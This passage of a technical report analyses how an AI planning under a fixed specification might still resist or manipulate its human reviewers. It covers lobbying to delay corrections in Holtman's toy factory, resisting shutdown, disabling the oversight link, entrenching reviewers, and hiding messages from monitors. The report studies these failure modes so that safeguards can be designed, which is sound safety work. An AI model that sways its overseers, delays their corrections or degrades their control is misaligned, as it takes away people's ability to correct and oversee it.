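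Two thousand cases are enough to estimate a single probability to within about 2 percentage points. If the cases are split among 26 companies, each company has about 77, and the margin grows to about 11 points unless the oracle can apply what it learns about one company to another.

The equivalent for a specification would be to pick some periods at random and hold the cap at 10 during them, whatever the reviewers decide. This is riskier than erasing an answer, because the plant would be ignoring corrections that might be urgent. With one review a year, collecting 2,000 cases would take 2,000 years even if the plant ignored every decision. The record would also cover only the plans the AI had tried, and its designers would be unlikely to want it to practise persuading the reviewers.

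An approach that can yield more data is to look for past cases that resemble the intervention. Holtman suggested that an oracle learn from times when people saw an answer to an unrelated question. If a forecast for one company does not affect the other 25, 200,000 questions provide up to 5 million usable outcomes instead of 2,000. But investors who read a gloomy forecast for one company may sell shares in its competitors too. Deciding which answers are unrelated requires some of the causal knowledge the data were supposed to provide.

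The plant might use the periods between reviews in the same way. If the calendar alone determines when reviews happen, the cap stays at 10 in those periods regardless of the news, and the delivery rate should come out at the correct 60%. This works only if the supplier isn't already reacting to the review it expects next.

Designers can also write down the causal structure themselves and let the AI learn the numbers. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does this for agents that see only part of their environment. It splits the environment's state into separate variables and treats a change in the environment as an intervention on some of them. The planner can then evaluate a policy under a specified intervention, such as do(cap = 10). It can also track how likely it is that various changes have already happened. The paper proves that the planning problem keeps a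 mathematical property that standard solution methods rely on. However, a planner whose designers wrongly drew an arrow from the cap to the supplier would still predict full deliveries 84% of the time.

### A model that ignores the action

A learned model can be useless for planning even if it fits every observation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a prediction function that takes the present state and the agent's action but never uses the action. One version is a table of every recorded state and the state that followed it. Another simulates the agent's own computer and predicts the future from what that simulated computer would do.

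Suppose the plant's AI has always ordered 10 units when the cap was 10. A model that predicts 10 units whenever the cap is 10 has always been right, but it would also predict 10 units if the AI ordered 5 or shut down the plant. A planner using this model would get the same prediction for every option. The version with the simulated computer could be worse, because it would forecast the AI's usual behaviour and return that as the result of whichever plan the planner was considering.

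Holtman relies on exploration and simplicity to rule out such models. If the AI sometimes orders a random amount, output varies while the cap stays the same, and a model that predicts output from the cap alone starts to make mistakes. The giant table can still fit the record if no state occurs twice, since it just gets longer. But the rule "the plant makes what the AI ordered" stays short as the record grows, so a learning system that prefers compact models will choose it. Holtman says this will usually produce a correct model if the record is large enough.

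This argument is convincing for the AI's own actions but not for the reviewers' decisions, because the AI's random actions don't set the cap at random, nor should they. The explanation in which the supplier reacts to the cap needs three probabilities: how often the reviewers keep the cap, and how often the supplier delivers in each case. The explanation with the news needs five. Both fit the record equally well, so an AI that prefers simpler models will choose the first and expect 84%, even if the true figure is 60%.

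Researchers can test for this kind of error by changing the situation. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes seven such tests for models of several agents moving around a small arena. Six alter the layout, and the seventh changes the relation between a cue and how the environment behaves, so a model that learned to rely on the cue will fail. A similar test in the plant would need periods when the reviewers changed the cap without any bad news. However, Holtman notes that in a complex environment some combinations of record, state and action will always remain untested.

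### What capable agents must have learned

A series of theorems suggests that sufficiently capable agents will have learned how their environments work, even if nobody gave them a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for any agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment. More precisely, someone who saw the agent's decision after every such change could reconstruct the environment's causal graph and its probabilities.

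The reconstruction works by mixing interventions and finding the probability at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose ordering extra materials gains 3 if intervention A happens and loses an unknown amount x if intervention B happens. An ideal agent knows only that A has probability p and B has probability 1 − p. If it starts to order the materials when p reaches 0.25, then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × x, so x must be 1. Repeating this kind of test enough times reveals the whole model, except in some finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. In a simulation of 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, the reconstruction became less accurate as the agent's decisions got worse.

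The proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed, that it copes with changes to every variable in the environment, and that its decisions don't affect the environment. The last assumption excludes almost everything the plant's AI does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes how other drivers behave, which is fairly close to an AI that influences its reviewers.

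These theorems can cover human decisions if the reviewers' choice is one of the variables. But they then assume an agent that already decides well when somebody sets that choice by hand, and the question here is whether training can produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. An agent with only the plant's record of caps and deliveries therefore couldn't learn one, however intelligent it was.

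Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in an environment that does not change. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an estimate P̂ calculated from the agent's choices satisfies

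|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent with n = 51 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For an event with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable and still know little about rare events, which might include a change of specification. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the environment, but reviewers' opinions are hard to see.

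Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The agents needed to plan ahead for this to work because, as the paper also proves, an agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

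More recent papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. When the agent sees the full state, its behaviour approximately reveals how the environment responds to each of its actions. When it sees only part of the state, Nayebi proves just that it must have some form of memory and a state from which it can make predictions.

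However, an agent can know the effects of its own actions without knowing the effects of fixing the cap. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The cap and the deliveries in a single period are such a pair. The agent needs to know the direction of cause only if it has to cope with an intervention on one of them, as it does when planning under do(cap = 10).

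### Where a language model would keep its specification

In Holtman's designs, people can identify the node they want to hold fixed. An agent built on a language model usually has no such node. It reads its instructions as text, and the same network interprets them, predicts what will happen and decides what to do.

The easiest thing to try is an instruction such as "assume that your instructions will never change". But nothing forces the model to treat this sentence as an intervention when it makes predictions, and it may instead take the sentence as evidence about the situation. Models that learn by imitation are already prone to a related error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the "causal delusion" that can arise when a system learns from recordings of experts who knew something it can't see. Suppose managers ignored an upcoming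 review only when they had private assurances that the cap would stay. A system that copied them might ignore a review and then treat its own behaviour as a sign that the cap was safe. One remedy is to let the system act for itself during training while an expert or a simulator responds, but people would then have to provide realistic responses from reviewers.

Designers could instead try to hold the specification fixed inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite an encouraging experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found the network's internal representation of the board, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. This happened even for positions outside the network's training data.

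A specification would be much harder to edit. Everyone agrees on what is on an Othello board, so researchers can check that they have found the right representation. With a specification, they would have to find the network's forecast of which instructions will apply later, if it has one, and hold that forecast fixed without disturbing the network's understanding of present instructions. The same forecast might also appear in its predictions about suppliers and reviewers. The theorem about general agents doesn't guarantee that there is anything suitable to edit. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world, but they stress that this doesn't show the agent uses such a model to plan.

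A third possibility is to apply the intervention during training. The designers could score every episode with the specification in force at the start, even if the AI found a way to alter it. This needs no access to the network's internals, and the AI would gain nothing in training by tampering. But it wouldn't show what the AI had learned. A system that leaves the specification alone because changing it earns nothing would behave the same in training as one that expects to be caught, and the two could behave differently when nobody was watching.

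The remaining option is to keep the world model outside the language model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write small programs describing how the environment works. A separate verifier would check each program and send back counterexamples, and a planner would use the finished program to choose actions. In such a program, the cap could be an explicit variable that people set to 10. The paper is a research agenda, and the programs would contain only the language model's hypotheses about what causes what.

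Delgrange's proposal also lets the language model revise the specification. In his example of a delivery robot, a blocked corridor makes part of the specification impossible to meet, so the language model rewrites both that part and the program, then sends the program back to the verifier. He suggests using successful verification as a reward in training. A model that writes both the program and the specification could earn that reward by making the specification easier to meet. To keep the benefit of a fixed specification, people would have to control its text themselves.

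Some external models would have no variable to fix. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that some systems predict only what they need for their task. MuZero, for example, searches through possible moves with a model that predicts rewards and values without reconstructing what the system would observe. If such a system learned from rewards that followed a changing cap, the effects of those changes would be mixed into its predicted values, and designers couldn't separate them by editing one variable.

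Wang and colleagues also warn that a planner tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 15. Errors are likely to be largest where the model has the least data, and it may have little data about a world in which the specification never changes in response to the AI. The planner could then prefer a plan that tampers with the reviewers only because the model is wrong about what would follow.

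Shutdown tests on current models can't show whether the intervention would work. In these tests, researchers tell a model they are about to switch it off or change its instructions, and see whether it resists. Nobody has fixed the specification in the model's planning, so the tests measure its behavior without the intervention. They can still show how strong a motive the intervention would have to remove. To measure the intervention's effect, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without it, as Holtman did with his car factory agent. For a language model, they would first need to find where in the model to apply it.

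## What a guarantee proved under a fixed specification is worth

Even a perfect forecast under do(cap = 10) assumes that the plant's cap never changes, but the cap can change while the AI is running the plant. If a verifier approves a plan in the edited model, its proof therefore covers only the case where the cap stays at 10.

This seems to break guaranteed safe AI's requirement that the world model cover every effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues even want the model, where feasible, to err toward including too many possible outcomes, and the edit deliberately removes one, a change of cap. However, their definition doesn't restrict how a system arrives at its plans, so the AI could choose a plan using the edited model and the verifier could then check it using an unedited one. If the verifier uses only the edited model, people need to know how much risk the edit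 can hide.

### A bound on the hidden risk

The following argument is original to this report. It concerns one policy and one kind of harm whose definition doesn't depend on the cap, such as a toxic spill. If the policy runs in both models with the same weather, equipment faults and other chance events, every variable has the same inputs in both runs until the cap in the unedited model changes from 10. The runs can therefore differ only after that change.

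Let H be the harm and D the event that the specification departs from s₀ before the plan ends. If H happens in the unedited model without a departure, it also happens in the edited one. Otherwise it happens together with D. This gives

P(H) ≤ P(H | do(S = s₀)) + P(D)

The same argument works with the two models swapped, so the two probabilities of harm differ by at most P(D).

Suppose the verifier certifies a spill risk of at most 1% in the edited model, and the chance of a departure is 5%. The real risk can then be as high as 6%, but only if every departure leads to a spill that the edited model doesn't already count. If a fifth of departures lead to spills, the real risk is at most 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 2%.

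Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of departure in each of ten periods, this lower limit is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The bound above also gives about 60%, because the chance of at least one departure is about 40%.

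The formula treats ε as a given number, but the chance of a departure depends on the plan. Suppose the worn link to the review office has a 5% chance of garbling the cap, and repairs reduce this to 1%. The certified spill risk is 1% under both plans, so adding the chance of a garbled cap gives a real risk of at most 6% under "work", which skips the repairs, and 2% under "maintain", which makes them. The AI chooses "work", which scores 20 against 19, because its score does not depend on how rare departures are. Skipping the repairs weakens the guarantee, but a verifier that uses only the edited model cannot detect this.

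### Revisions, corruption and dead links

The bound counts every change of cap as a departure, including changes people want. After a proper revision, the verifier can check the AI's new plan under the new cap. Suppose proper revisions account for 4 of the 5 percentage points and garbled messages for the other, and the verifier certifies a spill risk of at most 1% after each proper revision. The spill risk is then at most 1% + 0.04 × 1% + 1% = 2.04%, instead of 6%.

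A revision can still be a mistake. In one of Holtman's examples, people switch the car factory in his toy world from petrol cars to electric ones and later change their minds, which increases the risk of runaway global warming. The agent lets them because its design leaves people in control. Holtman says his method mainly makes the agent safer, not the whole toy world.

Corruption is different because nobody has decided on the new value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a running system and handing over to a trusted backup if there are signs that its world model is wrong. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. But any change of cap contradicts a model in which the cap is fixed, so a simple monitor would hand over to the backup after every proper revision. The monitor needs to check whether the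 reviewers authorised the change. If they did, the AI should plan again and the verifier should check the new plan; otherwise, the backup should take over.

A digital signature can expose a garbled or forged message, but not a decision made by misled reviewers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from sensors, memory and processors that provably reveal failure or tampering. Such parts could make undetected faults in the link rarer without any help from the AI, but they can't protect the reviewers' judgement either.

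The bound also doesn't cover silent failures of the link, where the reviewers may decide on a cap of 5 while the AI continues to apply 10. The specification in force hasn't departed from s₀, so the certified risk of 1% is correct, but it applies to a specification that people have abandoned. "Strip" has this effect, since taking the link apart makes the edited model more accurate and leaves the reviewers without control. A low chance of departure is therefore good only if proper revisions still get through.

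Certificates that expire can help with both problems. At each renewal, the reviewers can confirm that the cap in the AI's computer is the one they want. If the chance of a departure is 5% a year, the chance during a three-month certificate is only about 1.3%. Short certificates add little protection if nobody checks the cap at renewal, because undetected departures carry over from one certificate to the next.

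### The chance that the AI sways its reviewers

To use the bound, people need an upper limit on P(D), which includes the chance that the plan changes the reviewers' minds. The guaranteed safe AI literature of 2024 to 2026 does not appear to directly address an AI's influence on the people who write its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a related problem, that an AI trained on human feedback might take control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want. They also mention a very cautious type of specification that requires an AI to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. That would protect the reviewers, but it would also rule out tasks such as running a plant, which require the AI to influence the outside world.

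Their framework reduces the motive to loosen the specification by requiring it to have a limited range of values, so that a system can satisfy it completely and has no reason to push further. A looser specification can then benefit only a plan that falls short of the current one.

For human behaviour in general, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should contain a set of ways a person might behave, and that the verifier should check the plan against each. If this set includes every possible response to the AI's messages, it includes some in which the reviewers change the cap, so the verifier can't rule out a departure and the bound is useless. If the set is smaller, the proof depends on the assumption that no message could produce a response outside it. Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether that assumption holds. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive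 more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. Reviewers could likewise become less careful after years of accurate reports.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender says Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic strongly expects it to fail and asks how anyone would build a model that is sure to include everything people might do. In a discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one worry is that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of its output. Penalising complicated outputs might limit this, but a sceptic replies that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out.

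An AI that plans under a fixed specification has no direct motive to do either, so designers can reasonably expect it to sway its reviewers less often than an AI that gains from a new specification. This expectation is a reason to prefer the design, but it doesn't provide the number needed for the bound.

### Conflict with people who exist only in the model

The bound applies to a policy the AI has already chosen. The intervention also affects which policy the AI chooses, because the edited model continues past the point where the real specification would change. People in that model may send a correction, see that it has no effect, and try something else.

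Holtman simulated this in the second version of his car factory. As before, people ask for electric cars after the agent's sixth action, and the agent can delay the request by lobbying. But now, if the factory keeps making petrol cars, people try the terminal again without success and conclude that the system has a fault. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment that only petrol cars need. Lobbying can delay this attack too.

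The attack never happens in reality, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But to calculate its balancing term, the agent simulates a future in which it ignores the update, and in that future the people attack.

Holtman ran the simulation with eleven values of the lobbying power L between 0 and 5. The agent lobbied the real people only at the five values from 0.4 to 0.8.

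A rough calculation, ignoring discounting, shows why lobbying can gain more points than it gives up. If L is 0.5, four acts of lobbying give up one petrol car each, or 8 points altogether. They delay the real update by two steps, which also delays the simulated attack by two steps. A step of petrol production is worth 20 points under the old function, and a step of electric production after the attack is worth 10, so the delay gains 2 × (20 − 10) = 20 points. In the first version of the factory, nobody attacked, so the payment covered petrol production for the rest of the factory's life and a delay gained nothing.

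The agent therefore delays a real correction because of an attack that will never happen. The bound does not reveal this, because the lobbying happens before the update, while the two models still agree, and makes an early departure less likely.

At the highest values of L, the simulated agent can presumably hold off the attack by lobbying after the update, so it does not need to delay the update. Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. This may happen only in a toy world where lobbying is the only defence. An agent whose power grows gradually would also still pass through the range in which it lobbies. Holtman also doubts that anyone can remove the remaining incentive in every real case.

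The problem extends beyond the balancing term. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the same account of ITC, whose planning world also contains people without a working terminal. The example of people who use bombs when a shutdown button won't go down has the same structure. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes such faults to the AI ignoring most of the probability of what will actually happen.

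A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Stop button towards a causal solution*, raises a related worry that an AI designed to respond to people's wish to shut it down might lock the doors to its shutdown button. This could happen if people want to press the button for ordinary reasons but the AI responds only to wishes that an intervention has produced. The commenter says they may have misunderstood the design. Holtman's agents avoid this failure because they read the actual signal at every step, whatever caused it.

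### The cost of being unprepared

A more ordinary drawback is that the AI doesn't prepare for revisions, as in Holtman's factory with the optional extra equipment. Building the equipment stops production for a step, which loses 10 petrol cars, or 20 points. Afterwards the factory can make 16 petrol cars a step instead of 10, which adds 12 points a step until people ask for electric cars.

| Step at which the agent can build | Steps of use before the update | Net gain, ignoring discounting |
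|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 36 − 20 = 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 |

The agent with the balancing term builds the equipment in all four cases, although it loses points in the last two.

Being unprepared for a revision can also be dangerous, because the AI's new plan has to start from whatever state the old plan left behind. Suppose the plant's AI saves money by loading enough of a chemical for 10 units, and the chemical will leak unless the plant uses all of it in the next period. This is a good plan under do(cap = 10). If the reviewers then cut the cap to 5, the plant must either exceed the cap or let the chemical leak. The verifier can't approve either option, even though the earlier certificate was correct. Scoring each plan under several possible caps, as causal indifference does, would discourage the AI from loading so much.

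When people decide on a change in advance, a simpler remedy is to include dates in the specification. If the reviewers decide in March to lower the cap in June, they can immediately enter "10 until June, then 5" as the new s₀. The AI will prepare for the cut, and it gains nothing by trying to prevent it because the whole schedule is fixed in its model. The plant would still be unprepared for an emergency cut.

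### A second check in the unedited model

Designers could try to keep the benefits of the intervention and add a separate safeguard for the machinery. The AI would score its plans under do(cap = 10) as before, but it could carry out only those that pass a second check in the unedited model. The obvious check is a duty to keep the machinery running:

P(machinery works at the end | π) ≥ a set minimum

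Suppose the link has a 5% chance of wearing out unless the AI repairs it. There is also a 3% chance that the reviewers will decide to close their office, perhaps because they have found a better way to oversee the plant. Under a new plan, "entrench", the AI repairs the link and spends 1 more on a campaign that is certain to keep the office open.

| Plan | Score under do(cap = 10) | Chance that the machinery works at the end |
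|---|---|---|
| Strip | 21 | 0% |
| Work | 20 | 92% |
| Maintain | 19 | 97% |
| Entrench | 18 | 100% |

With a minimum of 95%, the AI chooses "maintain", as the designers want. With a minimum of 99%, only "entrench" passes, so the AI interferes with the reviewers' decision about their own office. The same would happen with the 95% minimum if the chance of closure rose to 6%. The intervention cut one chain of arrows, but the duty adds another, from the plan through the reviewers to the check, which again gives the AI a motive to control the reviewers.

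Exempting closures that the reviewers choose gives the AI the opposite motive. If it can persuade them to close the office for a 0.5-point deduction, it no longer has to repair the link and scores 19.5, which is more than it would get from "maintain".

The alternative is a limit on the damage that a plan causes. Let π₀ be a default plan that leaves the machinery alone, such as "work". The limit is

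P(machinery fails under π but would have survived under π₀) ≤ δ

where δ is a small number such as 1%. "Strip" fails this check because it destroys machinery that would have survived 92% of the time. "Work" passes, and the AI chooses it. The AI has no reason to campaign against closing the office, because a closure that would have happened under the default plan doesn't count against it. But it has no reason to repair the link either, so people have to do that themselves.

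This limit also stops the AI from making up for damage by influencing people. Suppose the AI's plan is to lay a pipe, with a 4% chance of cutting the cable, and to campaign against the closure, which otherwise has a 3% chance of happening. The overall chance of failure rises by only about 1 percentage point. But the formula compares the two plans case by case, so it still counts almost the full 4%, and the AI can't lay the pipe.

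Whether neglect counts as damage depends on this choice of default. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. If a working link is the default level and "maintain" is one of the alternatives, "work" causes harm whenever the link wears out. Avoiding harm under this definition therefore requires repair, unless designers restrict the alternatives to leaving the machinery alone.

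A sensible compromise is to impose the duty for equipment and the limit for people. The usual way to keep a cable working is to repair it, so a duty to keep it working creates a fairly mild motive, especially if the cable's tests are hard to forge. The AI might still resist attempts to replace the cable, so people should be able to cancel the duty. A duty to keep reviewers in place and attentive gives the AI much more reason to manage what they think and do.

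The value of a check also depends on how designers use it. If the AI can submit plans until one passes, its search may find a plan like "entrench" even though the campaign adds nothing to its score. Handing over to a backup after one refusal puts much less pressure on the reviewers. The check also needs its own world model. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a model's evidence about a system depends on how independent the two are. If the check relies on the AI's own model, a single error could lead the AI to propose a harmful plan and the check to approve it.

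People can also keep the estimated chance of departure out of the AI's search entirely. The verifier would report it to them along with the certified risk of harm, and they would decide how much maintenance to pay for. In the earlier example, having a human crew repair the link reduces the chance of departure from 5% to 1% and the upper limit on the spill risk from 6% to 2%, and the AI never has to value the link.
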